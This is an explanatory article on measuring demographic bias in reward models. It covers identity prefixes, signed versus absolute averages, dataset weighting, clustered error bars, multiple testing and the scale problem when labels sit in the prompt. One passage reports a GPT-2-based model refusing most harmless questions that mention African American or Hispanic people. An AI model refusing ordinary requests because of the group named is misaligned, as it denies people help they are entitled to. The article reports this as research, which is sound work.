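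A broader version of the explanation, that people dislike chatbots that sound human, is hard to reconcile with the Reddit results. Cheng and colleagues measured how human a text sounds by using GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how likely the text is after "he said" or "she said" with how likely it is after "it said". Text with many personal pronouns, especially "I", tends to score high. By this measure, the preferred responses sounded less human than the rejected ones in five preference datasets, including both that Kumar and colleagues used.

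"I am a woman." scored higher than no prefix almost every time on legaladvice. If a general dislike of human-sounding text were the cause, the prefix should have lowered scores on the Reddit data as well. Cheng and colleagues also found that preferred responses had a less feminine tone, which would predict a disadvantage for "woman", but neither dataset shows one.

This evidence is limited because it is about tone, not explicit labels, and the differences in tone were small. In the dataset with the largest difference, preferred responses were only about 4% less human-like by this measure. A reward model could learn to penalize chatty answers and still reward an answer that opens with a fact about its author. On an advice forum, a fact such as "I am a lawyer" is often a reason to trust the advice.

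An identity statement may still lower the score because it clashes with the kind of text around it. Kumar and colleagues' design can't confirm this, because they tested each reward model on the kind of data it was trained on. Models trained on Reddit votes scored only human answers, and models trained on Anthropic's crowdworker data scored only machine-written ones. Giving Reddit comments to a reward model trained on Anthropic's data would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the training data. If the prefix still lowered the score, a clash with machine-written text couldn't be the reason. A second test could add "I am an AI." to chatbot responses. This is as odd a way to begin a recipe as "I am a woman.", but it's true, so comparing the two prefixes would show whether the model penalizes the false claim or just the odd opening.

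None of this explains why "white" beat "black" on Anthropic's data, since both statements describe a human and would be equally false coming from a chatbot. Kumar and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of human bias in the data, but they don't say how the bias got there.

Chehbouni and colleagues' audit suggests one way that training data could produce such shifts. They found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts of Anthropic's dataset, while "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness prompts. They then trained three older language models on the dataset's comparisons and asked them harmless questions that named various groups. The model based on GPT-2 refused 92% of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 20% of those that mentioned older people.

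To check whether the training data caused the refusals, the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. Refusals fell for almost all the terms. This is good evidence that the models had learned to associate some groups' names with harmful conversations. A reward model trained on the same comparisons could have learned the same association. In that case, adding "I am black." would lower a score because "black" often appeared near text that people had marked as harmful.

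That remains a guess about Kumar and colleagues' models, because Chehbouni and colleagues studied refusals by language models, not scores from reward models, and put the group names in the questions. For the guess to hold, the connection would also have to be weaker for "white" than for "black". One could test this by training a reward model on the helpfulness part alone and seeing whether the gap between the two labels shrinks.

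### How far the results reach

Kumar and colleagues tested only one wording for each group. They used "I am a woman." but not "As a woman, I'd suggest..." or "I'm female", which might have scored quite differently, so some of the effect may come from the wording rather than the group. A finding that "woman" scores higher than "man" would be more convincing if it held across a dozen wordings of each. The race results need this check more because they varied more between models.

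The prefixes also included no labels for Asian, Indigenous or non-binary people, or for age, religion or disability. No prefix combined race and gender, so the separate bonuses for "black" and "woman" on Reddit data don't show how "I am a black woman" would affect scores. The two bonuses might add up, or the second label might make little difference after the first.

All seven base models date from 2021 to 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Developers now build reward models on much more capable language models and train them on newer and more varied preference data. The direction of the shift changed between two datasets even with the same base models, so there is little reason to assume, without testing, that a current reward model would show the Reddit order.

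All these results are also for labels on the response, not in the user's message.

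## How can results be averaged without losing the direction?

Kumar and colleagues had nine prefix pairs, seven base models and six datasets, enough for 378 winrates. To make the results manageable, they reduced each combination of model and dataset to one average for gender and one for race. They note that these averages show how strongly prefixes affect a model's scores, but not which prefix it scores higher.

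### Recomputing the legal-advice averages

For the Llama 2 7B reward model trained on legaladvice, the published gender average is 0.441. It is the mean of three winrate deviations with their signs removed:

(0.4297 + 0.4884 + 0.4046) / 3 = 0.441

The three numbers are for "man" over no prefix, "woman" over no prefix, and "woman" over "man". The average would still be 0.441 if "man" had beaten "woman" by the same margin, or if the copy with no prefix had beaten both. Each of the three comparisons could favor either side, so eight different results have this average.

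Restoring the signs isn't enough, because the signed average over the whole matrix is always zero, since mirrored entries cancel, and the average over half the matrix depends on how the analyst ordered the prefixes. For example, comparing "man" with no prefix contributes +0.4297 to the half-matrix average. Reversing the comparison changes that to −0.4297 and lowers the average from 0.441 to 0.154.

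One way around this is to average each prefix's deviations against all the others. "Woman" then gets +0.45, "man" +0.01 and no prefix −0.46. For race, "black" gets +0.37, "Hispanic" +0.12, "white" −0.04 and no prefix −0.45. These figures keep the direction, but the +0.01 for "man" combines a large positive deviation against no prefix with a large negative one against "woman". A signed average is easiest to interpret when it covers a single prefix pair across several datasets or models.

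The published accuracy figure for gender, 0.053 or 5.3 points, understates the change when the two answers have different prefixes. It is the mean over all nine cells of the matrix, including the three diagonal cells, where both answers have the same prefix and accuracy barely changes. Without those cells, the average change is 7.9 points. For race, leaving out the diagonal raises the published figure from 5.4 points to 7.1.

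Race labels seem to affect accuracy slightly more than gender labels when the diagonal is included, but they affect it less when the diagonal is left out. The diagonal makes up a third of the gender matrix but only a quarter of the race matrix, so it lowers the gender average more. The averages for the other base models presumably have the same problem. If GPT-J's diagonal cells are also close to zero, its published gender average of 13.9 points corresponds to about 21 points for answers with different prefixes.

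### The signed average and the average magnitude

Take one prefix pair, such as "woman" and "man", and its winrate deviations on n datasets. Let P be the sum of the positive deviations, where "woman" wins, and Q the sum of the negative ones with their minus signs removed. Then:

signed average S = (P − Q) / n

average magnitude M = (P + Q) / n

P and Q can't be negative, so subtracting one from the other can't give a larger result than adding them. More exactly, the difference between P and Q equals their sum minus twice the smaller of the two:

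|S| = M − 2 × min(P, Q) / n

The signed average can therefore never be larger in size than the average magnitude. The two are equal only when P or Q is zero, meaning all the nonzero deviations have the same sign. The same proof works for weighted averages if both use the same positive weights.

The signed average (S) and the average magnitude (M) can be combined to calculate how much of the shift went each way. The part that favours "woman" is (M + S)/2, and the part that favours "man" is (M − S)/2. If S is +0.05 and M is 0.25, those parts are 0.15 and 0.10. If M is 0.05 instead, they are 0.05 and 0, so no shifts have cancelled out.

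### How much should each dataset count?

Suppose "woman" has a deviation of +0.30 against "man" on a dataset of 10,000 answers and −0.20 on another of 40,000. If the datasets count equally, the signed average is:

(0.30 − 0.20) / 2 = +0.05

If every answer counts equally, it is:

(10,000 × 0.30 − 40,000 × 0.20) / 50,000 = −0.10

The average favours "woman" when the datasets have equal weights and "man" when they are weighted by answers. The average magnitude hardly changes, at 0.25 and 0.22 respectively. The direction reverses when the first dataset has 40% of the weight, and reporting that figure lets readers judge whether the dataset should have more or less weight than that.

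Weighting by answers gives the most influence to whichever dataset was easiest to collect, while equal weighting depends on how the data are divided into datasets. With Kumar and colleagues' four Reddit forums and the full Anthropic dataset, Reddit gets 80% of the weight if the five datasets count equally, but about 36% if each comparison counts equally. The empty prefix came last on Reddit and first on Anthropic's data, so an overall figure for "woman" against no prefix could easily change sign depending on the rule.

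If a developer knows how people will use a model, it is better to weight each dataset by its expected share of that use. For a tenants' chatbot, legal advice should count more than explanations of black holes. If the use is unknown, equal weights are a reasonable default, but the analyst should choose the rule before seeing the results and publish each dataset's value alongside the average.

### A near-zero average on StereoSet

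Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a real case of cancellation using StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with possible continuations. One context is "My professor is a Hispanic man". The stereotypical continuation is that he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotypical one is that he is a legal citizen. They had reward models score both continuations and reported the log-odds of choosing the anti-stereotypical one. A negative value means the model tends to prefer the stereotype.

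The table gives their results for Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model. The counts of choices follow from the published log-odds.

| Category | Pairs | Anti-stereotype chosen | Log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 88 (36.4%) | −0.560 | −0.84 to −0.30 |
| Profession | 827 | 349 (42.2%) | −0.315 | −0.46 to −0.18 |
| Race | 976 | 558 (57.2%) | +0.289 | +0.16 to +0.42 |
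| Religion | 78 | 47 (60.3%) | +0.416 | 0.00 to +0.87 |
| All | 2,123 | 1,042 (49.1%) | −0.037 | −0.12 to +0.05 |

The model chose the stereotype in nearly two thirds of the gender pairs and avoided it in most of the race pairs, though the last row alone would make it look neutral. Gender and religion differ most, but the religion result comes from only 78 pairs and its interval reaches zero. Most of the cancellation is between race and profession, which together make up 85% of the pairs.

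Weighting the four categories equally would not have helped, since it gives 49.0% instead of 49.1%. Averaging the magnitudes does reveal the problem, because the categories are on average 9.7 percentage points away from an even split, while their signed average is only 1.0 point below it.

Splitting the results by category may still hide the direction. The race category combines sentences about many groups, so a model could avoid stereotypes about one group and prefer them for another, and these effects could cancel in the average. Each pair in the prefix test names two specific groups, which helps, but its results can still cancel across topics.

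### Changes that cancel within one dataset

Corrected and spoiled rankings can also cancel out within a single accuracy figure. Kumar and colleagues report that adding "I am a man." to only the better answers on legaladvice raised accuracy by 1.62 points, but they don't report how many rankings were corrected and how many were spoiled. The gain could mean 162 corrected rankings per 10,000 and none spoiled, or 1,000 corrected and 838 spoiled.

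A study of chat models shows how much the two counts can differ from the difference between them. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post so that the poster and the other person appeared in all four gender combinations. Four language models then judged whether the poster was to blame. The table compares two of the models when only the poster's gender changed.

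| Model | Comparisons | Verdicts changed | In women's favour | Against women | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 22,540 | 3,977 (17.6%) | 2,110 | 1,867 | +1.1% |
| Llama-70B | 22,536 | 1,001 (4.4%) | 618 | 383 | +1.0% |

The net effect is the share of verdicts that changed, multiplied by the difference between the shares of those changes that went in each direction. For Qwen-32B, that is 17.6% × (53.1% − 46.9%), or about 1.1%. The models have almost the same net effect, but Qwen-32B changed its verdict four times as often.

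Conversely, two models can have similar flip rates but differ in how strongly their flips favor one group. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) wrote scenarios in which a man and a woman propose different decisions, then swapped their genders. Llama3.1-8B changed its choice in 9.7% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 9.4%. The changes favored the woman's proposal 68.8% of the time for Llama3.1-8B and 98.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B. The net advantage for the woman's proposal was therefore 3.7 points for Llama3.1-8B and 9.1 points for Qwen3-14B.

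Some flips have nothing to do with gender. When Sharma and colleagues had Qwen-32B judge the same text five times, about 93% of its verdicts matched the majority. At that rate, two verdicts on the same text would differ roughly one time in ten, so chance could explain a large part of the 17.6%. Random flips should be about equally common in both directions, so they inflate the flip count but have little effect on the net figure.

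*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that measures this noise by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. Reward models don't choose words at random, so they should need less correction, but they still need some. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's repeat runs on StereoSet, rounding alone changed 0.2% to 4.3% of the choices.

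### When the winrates form a cycle

A list such as "black, Hispanic, white, none" assumes that the prefixes have a single order. Winrates don't guarantee one. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to three answers, each with three different openings:

| Answer | "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | No prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

"Woman" beats "man" on answers 1 and 3. "Man" beats no prefix on answers 1 and 2. No prefix beats "woman" on answers 2 and 3. Each winner has a winrate of 67%, but no ranking fits all three results. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

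Mean scores can't produce a cycle, because numbers can always be sorted. Here all three prefixes have a mean score of 2, which correctly suggests that none is ahead overall. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise notes that when a language model judges answers, comparing them by a single score, such as the mean, always gives a consistent order, while having the model compare them in pairs may not.

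With pairwise judging, a cycle can occur even on a single item. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies this case, in which a judge compares three models' answers to one instruction, two at a time, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kumar and colleagues' template could also produce cycles, because it doesn't give each copy a fixed score.

Strong winrates make cycles less likely. If the model ranks the labels consistently for each answer, that ranking can match at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three winrates can't add up to more than 200%. On legaladvice, "black" beat "Hispanic" on 81.9% of answers and "Hispanic" beat "white" on 73.4%. "White" could then have beaten "black" on at most 44.7% (it did on 20.6%), which rules out a cycle among the three. This reasoning doesn't strictly apply to the joint template, but the published winrates fit a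 single order.

The risk is greater when winrates are close to 50%, as they are for some race prefixes on Anthropic's data. In those cases, an analyst should check every pair before ranking the prefixes, and report any cycles.

### How precise is a winrate?

For a winrate w based on n independent answers, the usual 95% interval is:

w ± 1.96 × √(w(1 − w) / n)

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If "woman" won all 300 comparisons, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. An exact binomial interval, the kind Sharma and colleagues use, would run from 98.8% to 100%.

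A more common mistake is to treat related answers as independent. The Reddit data often contain several answers to one question, and Kumar and colleagues count each as a separate item. But a prefix that raises the score of one answer may well raise the scores of other answers to the same question. Suppose "woman" wins on 55% of 1,000 answers, five for each of 200 questions. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 51.9% to 58.1%, which seems to show a preference. If the five answers to a question always give the same result, there are only 200 independent observations, and the interval widens to 48.1% to 61.9%, which includes 50%.

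Real data usually fall somewhere between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) for such groups, or clusters. For every pair of items in a cluster, the correction adds a term that is positive when the two tend to be above or below average together. The corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. An analyst therefore has to calculate the correction rather than guess it.

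Resampling gives the same protection without a formula. The analyst draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together, and recalculates the winrate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters this way. Because all the prefix versions of an answer stay together, the method also works for averages over several pairs, which share the same text.

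Errors of this kind seem to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2026 work which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The correct intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

To measure a change in accuracy, the analyst should compare the results for each pair of answers before and after adding the prefixes, as Miller recommends for any two systems tested on the same questions. The precision then depends on how many verdicts flip. In the blame study, Qwen-32B's net effect of +1.1 points has a margin of about 0.5 points, while Llama-70B's similar effect has a margin of about 0.3 because fewer of its verdicts changed. Both margins are somewhat too narrow because they are calculated as if the two comparisons from each post were independent.

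None of these intervals accounts for the choice of prompt wording. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested the reward model InternLM2-7B on StereoSet and got overall log-odds of +0.373, with an interval of +0.29 to +0.46. When they added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence, the log-odds fell to −0.220, so the first interval was valid for only one prompt template. An analyst who tests several wordings can report the results as they would for different datasets, with a count of how often they agree.

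### Noise makes the average magnitude too large

Random error can push a signed deviation up or down, so it tends to cancel in a signed average. It doesn't cancel in an average magnitude, because every deviation counts as positive. A reward model with no preference would rarely get exactly 50% on a finite sample. With 100 independent answers per comparison, its expected average deviation from 50%, ignoring sign, would be about 0.04. Adding more prefix pairs or datasets of that size wouldn't lower this figure, but using 10,000 answers per comparison would lower it to about 0.004.

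Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common measures of differences between groups, including the mean absolute deviation, have this upward bias. They also show that ordinary resampling makes the bias worse by adding a second layer of noise, and that the resulting intervals often miss the true value. They propose using the variance instead and subtracting the part due to sampling error, with a further correction when resampling. On a real income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

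A similar correction works for winrates. Subtracting the squared standard error from each squared deviation gives an estimate that noise doesn't inflate on average. This would change almost nothing for the gender labels on legaladvice, where the average is 0.441. The correction matters when the average is small, because the whole effect could be noise.

### Related models are not independent evidence

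On the Reddit data, "woman" beat "man" in all 24 combinations of six models and four forums. If these were 24 independent coin tosses, the chance of a unanimous result would be about one in eight million. But the six models learned from the same votes on each forum, and three of them belong to the Llama family. Counting each forum as one observation raises the chance to one in eight.

This weakens the case for expecting the same direction from other preference data. Testing whether the direction holds there requires new datasets. It doesn't cast doubt on the individual results, since a winrate of 90.5% on legaladvice is far from chance.

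*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In another collection, two Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so picking only the best models for a test doesn't make them more independent. Ghazaryan and Dönmez acknowledge this problem in their own sample, where three of the five main models have a Llama 3 base and one of those three learned from data derived from another's data.

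An analyst can average within each model family first and then across families, so that three Llama models don't count three times. With only a few families, an interval for "reward models in general" would mean little, so listing the separate values is more informative.

### Testing many pairs at once

If none of Kumar and colleagues' 378 comparisons had a real effect, about 19 would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Someone who reported only the largest effects would have a list of preferences that looked convincing but were due to chance.

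Two standard corrections deal with this, and both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. With four tests, the largest p-value that is below its rank times 0.05/4 counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones.

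For p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04, the first two are significant under Holm's method and all four are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm's method is better when a single false claim about a group would do serious harm, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search for pairs to examine more closely. *evalci* applies either method to every pairwise comparison, so an analyst can't correct only for the comparisons that seem worth reporting.

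Liu and colleagues combine Holm's method with a sign-flip test, which suits prefix pairs well. If gender made no difference, each item's result would be equally likely to have either sign. They therefore flip the signs at random many times and check how often the average is at least as large as the real one. For Reddit answers, the signs of all the answers to the same question should flip together.

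### What to report

The table below shows a full report for one prefix pair, using the earlier two-dataset example. It assumes that grouping the answers by question doubled the standard errors. A positive deviation favours "woman" over "man".

| Data | Weighting rule | Answers (questions) | Signed deviation | 95% interval | Magnitude | Datasets favouring "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | none | 10,000 (2,500) | +0.30 | +0.284 to +0.316 | 0.30 | 1 of 1 |
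| Dataset B | none | 40,000 (8,000) | −0.20 | −0.209 to −0.191 | 0.20 | 0 of 1 |
| Both | equal per dataset | 50,000 (10,500) | +0.05 | +0.041 to +0.059 | 0.25 | 1 of 2 |
| Both | equal per answer | 50,000 (10,500) | −0.10 | −0.108 to −0.092 | 0.22 | 1 of 2 |

Both averages are statistically clear, since neither interval includes zero, but they have opposite signs. The last column and the gap between the signed deviation and the magnitude show why. To cover accuracy, the table would need two more columns, one for the rankings that the prefixes corrected and one for those they made incorrect.

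## Does the score also shift when the label is in the user's prompt?

The score did shift in the one reward model that Demir and colleagues tested. The same answer usually scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black one, or a man instead of a woman. But this shift is harder to interpret than one caused by a label on the answer, because reward models don't learn a common scale for different prompts.

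### The same answers under two prompts

Demir and colleagues used 1,737 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). About half are health questions, and the rest are general requests. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote both versions of each prompt. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed them and judged that both versions should get the same answer.

A small language model then wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Demir and colleagues had trained it on 10,000 conversations that mention no people, to keep its demographic bias low. They used a word list to drop any answer that referred to the person's gender or race, since an answer about "her doctor" would fit one prompt better than the other. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored each remaining answer under both versions of its prompt.

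| Prompts compared | First prompt scores higher | Mean gap | Mean absolute gap | Mean gap, answers written for first prompt | Mean gap, answers written for second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white and black | 69.0% | +0.243 | 0.508 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| male and female | 73.8% | +0.236 | 0.437 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

Demir and colleagues don't give margins of error or the number of answers that passed the filter, but chance probably doesn't explain their results. The totals for their dataset imply that the test covered at least 791 race pairs and 101 gender pairs. Counting all the answers to each pair as one observation would still give margins of only about 3 points for race and 9 for gender, unless the filter removed every answer to many of the pairs.

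The mean absolute gaps are about twice the mean gaps, so the shifts went both ways. For race, shifts favouring the white prompt contributed about 0.38 of the mean absolute gap of 0.51, and shifts favouring the black prompt contributed about 0.13. For gender, shifts favouring the male prompt contributed about 0.34 and shifts favouring the female prompt about 0.10.

### A constant preference and an own-prompt bonus

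The last two columns of the table show that the size of the gap depended on which prompt the answer was written for. Answers to the white prompt gained 0.331 from the word "white", while answers to the black prompt gained only 0.153. Demir and colleagues attribute this to a constant preference c for the white prompt, whatever the answer, and an own-prompt bonus b, which an answer receives when the reward model scores it under the prompt it was written for.

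For an answer to the white prompt, both effects favour "white". For an answer to the black prompt, the bonus favours "black" and so reduces the gap:

c + b = 0.331

c − b = 0.153

Adding the equations and halving gives c = 0.242. Subtracting them and halving gives b = 0.089. The same calculation for gender gives a constant preference of 0.234 for the male prompt and an own-prompt bonus of 0.146. The constant preference is larger than the bonus in both cases, so even answers to the black and female prompts scored higher on average under the white and male prompts.

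### Why the constant preference is hard to interpret

Suppose someone adds a number c(x) to every score that a Bradley-Terry reward model gives under prompt x, and a different number under every other prompt. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the difference stays the same:

(S(x, A) + c(x)) − (S(x, B) + c(x)) = S(x, A) − S(x, B)

The predicted preferences and the loss therefore stay the same too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this result for any function c(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves it for rankings of more than two answers as well, and shows that such a change doesn't affect the best policy under the usual training objective either.

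For example, suppose a careful answer and a vague answer about a rental deposit score 1.5 and 0.7 when the user is white, and 1.2 and 0.4 when the user is black. Both answers score higher with the white prompt. Adding 0.5 to both scores under the black prompt makes them 1.7 and 0.9, so both answers now score higher with the black prompt. The careful answer still leads by 0.8 under each prompt, so both versions of the reward model fit the preference data equally well.

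Preference data can't settle which version is right, because no rater compares an answer to a white user with an answer to a black user. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, discusses the general problem. With a fixed set of items, Bradley-Terry scores are unique up to a single added constant only if comparisons link all the items. If people compare text with text and code with code, but never text with code, their choices can't show whether a piece of text should score higher than a piece of code. The same problem applies to answers to the white and black versions of a prompt.

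The 69.0% and 73.8% winrates depend on these arbitrary numbers as much as the mean gaps do. Subtracting enough from every score under the white prompts would push the white winrate below 50% without making the reward model less accurate. Comparing against a prompt that mentions no race wouldn't help, because that prompt would have its own arbitrary number.

Something in the reward model's pretraining or preference data led to its constant preference, which raises scores under most of the white and male prompts. But another reward model trained on the same data could have the opposite preference and predict people's choices just as well. Training several reward models from different random starting points would show whether they all favour the same prompts. The preference matters in practice when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by filtering data with a fixed cut-off.

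### Why the own-prompt bonus is more informative

The own-prompt bonus doesn't have this problem, because it can be calculated from comparisons within each prompt. Let W be an answer written for the white prompt and B an answer written for the black prompt. The bonus is half of the following quantity, averaged over answers:

(S(white, W) − S(white, B)) − (S(black, W) − S(black, B))

The first bracket is W's lead over B under the white prompt, and the second is W's lead over B under the black prompt. Each bracket contains scores from only one prompt, so a constant added to every score under that prompt cancels. The average change in the lead is 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178 for race and 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.291 for gender.

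These changes are small. If W and B were tied under the black prompt, a lead of 0.178 under the white prompt would mean a predicted 54% chance that people prefer W. The equivalent figure for gender is 57%. Still, the prompts were supposed to call for the same answer, and the reward model's ranking depended slightly on who was asking.

Part of the race bonus may not be due to bias. The race filter checks only for the words "black" and "white", so an answer that mentions African Americans could get through, and it would fit the black prompt better. This matters less for gender, where the word list covers pronouns, family terms and titles, although names can still get through. Demir and colleagues also tested only one reward model, with answers from one small language model, so the size of the bonus could be quite different with other models.

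Putting the label in the response avoids the scale problem. Kumar and colleagues compared answers to the same question that began with "I am a woman." and "I am a man.", so any offset added to the scores for that question cancelled out. Their 90.5% winrate for "woman" on legal advice therefore shows how the model ranks answers, which it was trained to do. Demir and colleagues' 73.8% winrate for male prompts doesn't show this, so the two results aren't contradictory even though one favours women and the other favours men.

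A more informative test of prompt-side labels would score two different answers to each question and check whether changing the label changes which answer scores higher. For example, the reward model might score a detailed savings plan above a reassuring answer when the user is labeled white, but below it when the user is labeled black. A label that shifted both scores by the same amount couldn't cause that reversal.

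### Psychological profiles in the prompt

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) also kept the answer fixed and changed the description of the user, but it described the user's psychology instead of race or gender. It grouped 5,001 Reddit posts into six profiles using 26 psychological measures, such as anxiety and attitude to risk. One profile, "Distressed-Vulnerable", describes an anxious person who lacks confidence and wants reassurance.

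Of the 127 questions, 77 came from public opinion surveys and 50 were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that a new haircut looks bad. GPT-4o answered each question once without seeing a profile. Three reward models then each scored that answer seven times, once with the question alone and once with each of the six profiles placed before the question.

The table gives the change from the score without a profile as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, so that reward models that use different units can be compared.

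| Profile | ArmoRM | Skywork | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed-Vulnerable | +0.76 | −1.12 | −1.08 |
| Driven-Assertive | +0.31 | −1.02 | −1.11 |
| Self-Actualized | +0.77 | −1.09 | −0.91 |
| Supportive-Conventional | +0.58 | −1.02 | −0.90 |
| Nonconformist-Skeptical | +0.71 | −1.07 | −0.89 |
| Risk-Seeking-Detached | +0.61 | −1.12 | −1.16 |

All six profiles raised ArmoRM's scores and lowered Skywork's by a similar amount, so these two models seem to differ mainly in how they respond to profiles in general. The confident "Self-Actualized" profile shifted scores by +0.77 on ArmoRM and −1.09 on Skywork, almost the same as the distressed profile. These results make Harry and colleagues' reading of the first row much less convincing. They say that ArmoRM favours vulnerable users the most and Skywork penalizes them the most, and they warn that the choice of reward model could decide how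 well a chatbot treats such users.

For Skywork, the six values average −1.07 and lie within 0.10 of each other, so most of the shift probably comes from having any profile at all. Each profile is a long card with personality ratings, values, attitudes to risk and advice on how to communicate with the user, while the baseline has no card. A card of the same length about an average person would be a better baseline. ArmoRM's values vary more between profiles, with a difference of about 0.45 between the distressed and driven users.

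Some of the shifts may also be appropriate. Harry and colleagues argue that a reward model should give the same answer the same score for every user. But they also argue that chatbots should adapt their answers to the user, and they wrote the 50 dilemmas so that the right answer would depend on the user's psychology. If it does, GPT-4o's one generic answer can't be equally good for everyone. The choice of profile, including no profile, explained 22% to 60% of the variation in scores on the dilemmas, compared with 3% to 23% on the survey questions. One would expect this difference if the scores partly reflected how well the answer suited the user, although that wouldn't explain why ArmoRM's scores rose.

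The scale problem applies here too. Cohen's d removes differences in units between reward models, but it doesn't remove a constant added to every score under one prompt. A large enough constant would turn Skywork's −1.12 into +1.12 without changing how well Skywork fits the preference data. A Bradley-Terry score for a single answer doesn't predict whether the user will like it, though Harry and colleagues interpret higher scores that way and conclude that ArmoRM and Skywork can't both be right about distressed users. Finding out which answer a reward model scores higher for such a user would require a second answer, perhaps a gentler one. ArmoRM is a partial exception because it was trained partly on ratings of individual answers, which can put different prompts on the same scale.

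### Telling a reward model whose view to take

Elle tested whether naming a group in the prompt makes a reward model's preferences more like that group's. The label is supposed to change the scores here, but only in a way that brings them closer to the group's preferences.

The test used 493 multiple-choice questions from American surveys. For each question, Elle converted a reward model's scores for the possible answers into shares that add up to 100%:

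share of answer i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the answers)

Adding the same number to every score under a prompt doesn't change these shares, so this test doesn't have the scale problem. Elle then compared the shares with the real answers of people in the group. The comparison accounts for the order of the answers, so confusing "very good" with "somewhat good" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "very bad".

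The prompts covered 12 traits, including age, income, religion, race and political party. If the prompts worked, then, for example, asking for a Republican's view should have brought the scores closer to Republicans' answers.

Putting the label in the user's prompt had little effect. The effect sizes were 0.086 for a self-description, 0.148 for an instruction to answer "as if" one belonged to the group and 0.064 for a survey question with the answer filled in, on a scale where 0.1 usually counts as small. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001) but too small to matter much, although Elle describes the results as showing almost no statistically significant effects. Most reward models matched a group's opinions better without the prompt than with it.

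On StereoSet, the prompts changed how often five reward models chose stereotypes, but not in a consistent direction. Beaver moved significantly towards stereotypes in 73% of the tests and LLMBlender in 92%, while a DeBERTa model moved significantly away from them in 72%. Mentioning a group can therefore affect the scores without making them more representative of that group's views.

All seven reward models in the study date from 2023, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Newer reward models may follow such instructions better. The 2026 evidence is about language models that judge texts in words or ratings, and these models work differently from reward models with a scoring layer.

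### Telling a language model to judge as a member of a group

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 language models to rate how offensive, intimate or polite a text was, first without any profile and then as a member of a particular group, such as a Black woman. The researchers compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people of known gender, age, race and education.

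The models gave ratings on five-point scales with a description for each point, such as a scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". A rating of 4 therefore means the same thing with or without a profile, which makes an upward or downward shift easier to interpret than one in a reward model's scores.

Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, which were trained only to predict text. Among the 12 models also trained to follow instructions, it improved the match for five, worsened it for five and left it unchanged for two, with an average change close to zero.

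That average combined opposite effects on different groups. Telling the instruction-trained models to judge as a white person or a man brought their ratings slightly closer to those groups' ratings, while telling them to judge as a Black person, an Asian person or a woman moved their ratings further away. The match fell most for offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women on a scale from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to moving the average rating about a third of a point further from the group's real ratings on the five-point scale.

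Occhipinti and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes. The table shows how much each group's offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the average person's, and how much the group's profile, which was meant to reproduce that difference, changed the models' ratings.

| Group | Actual difference from the average person | Change in instruction-trained models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
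| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

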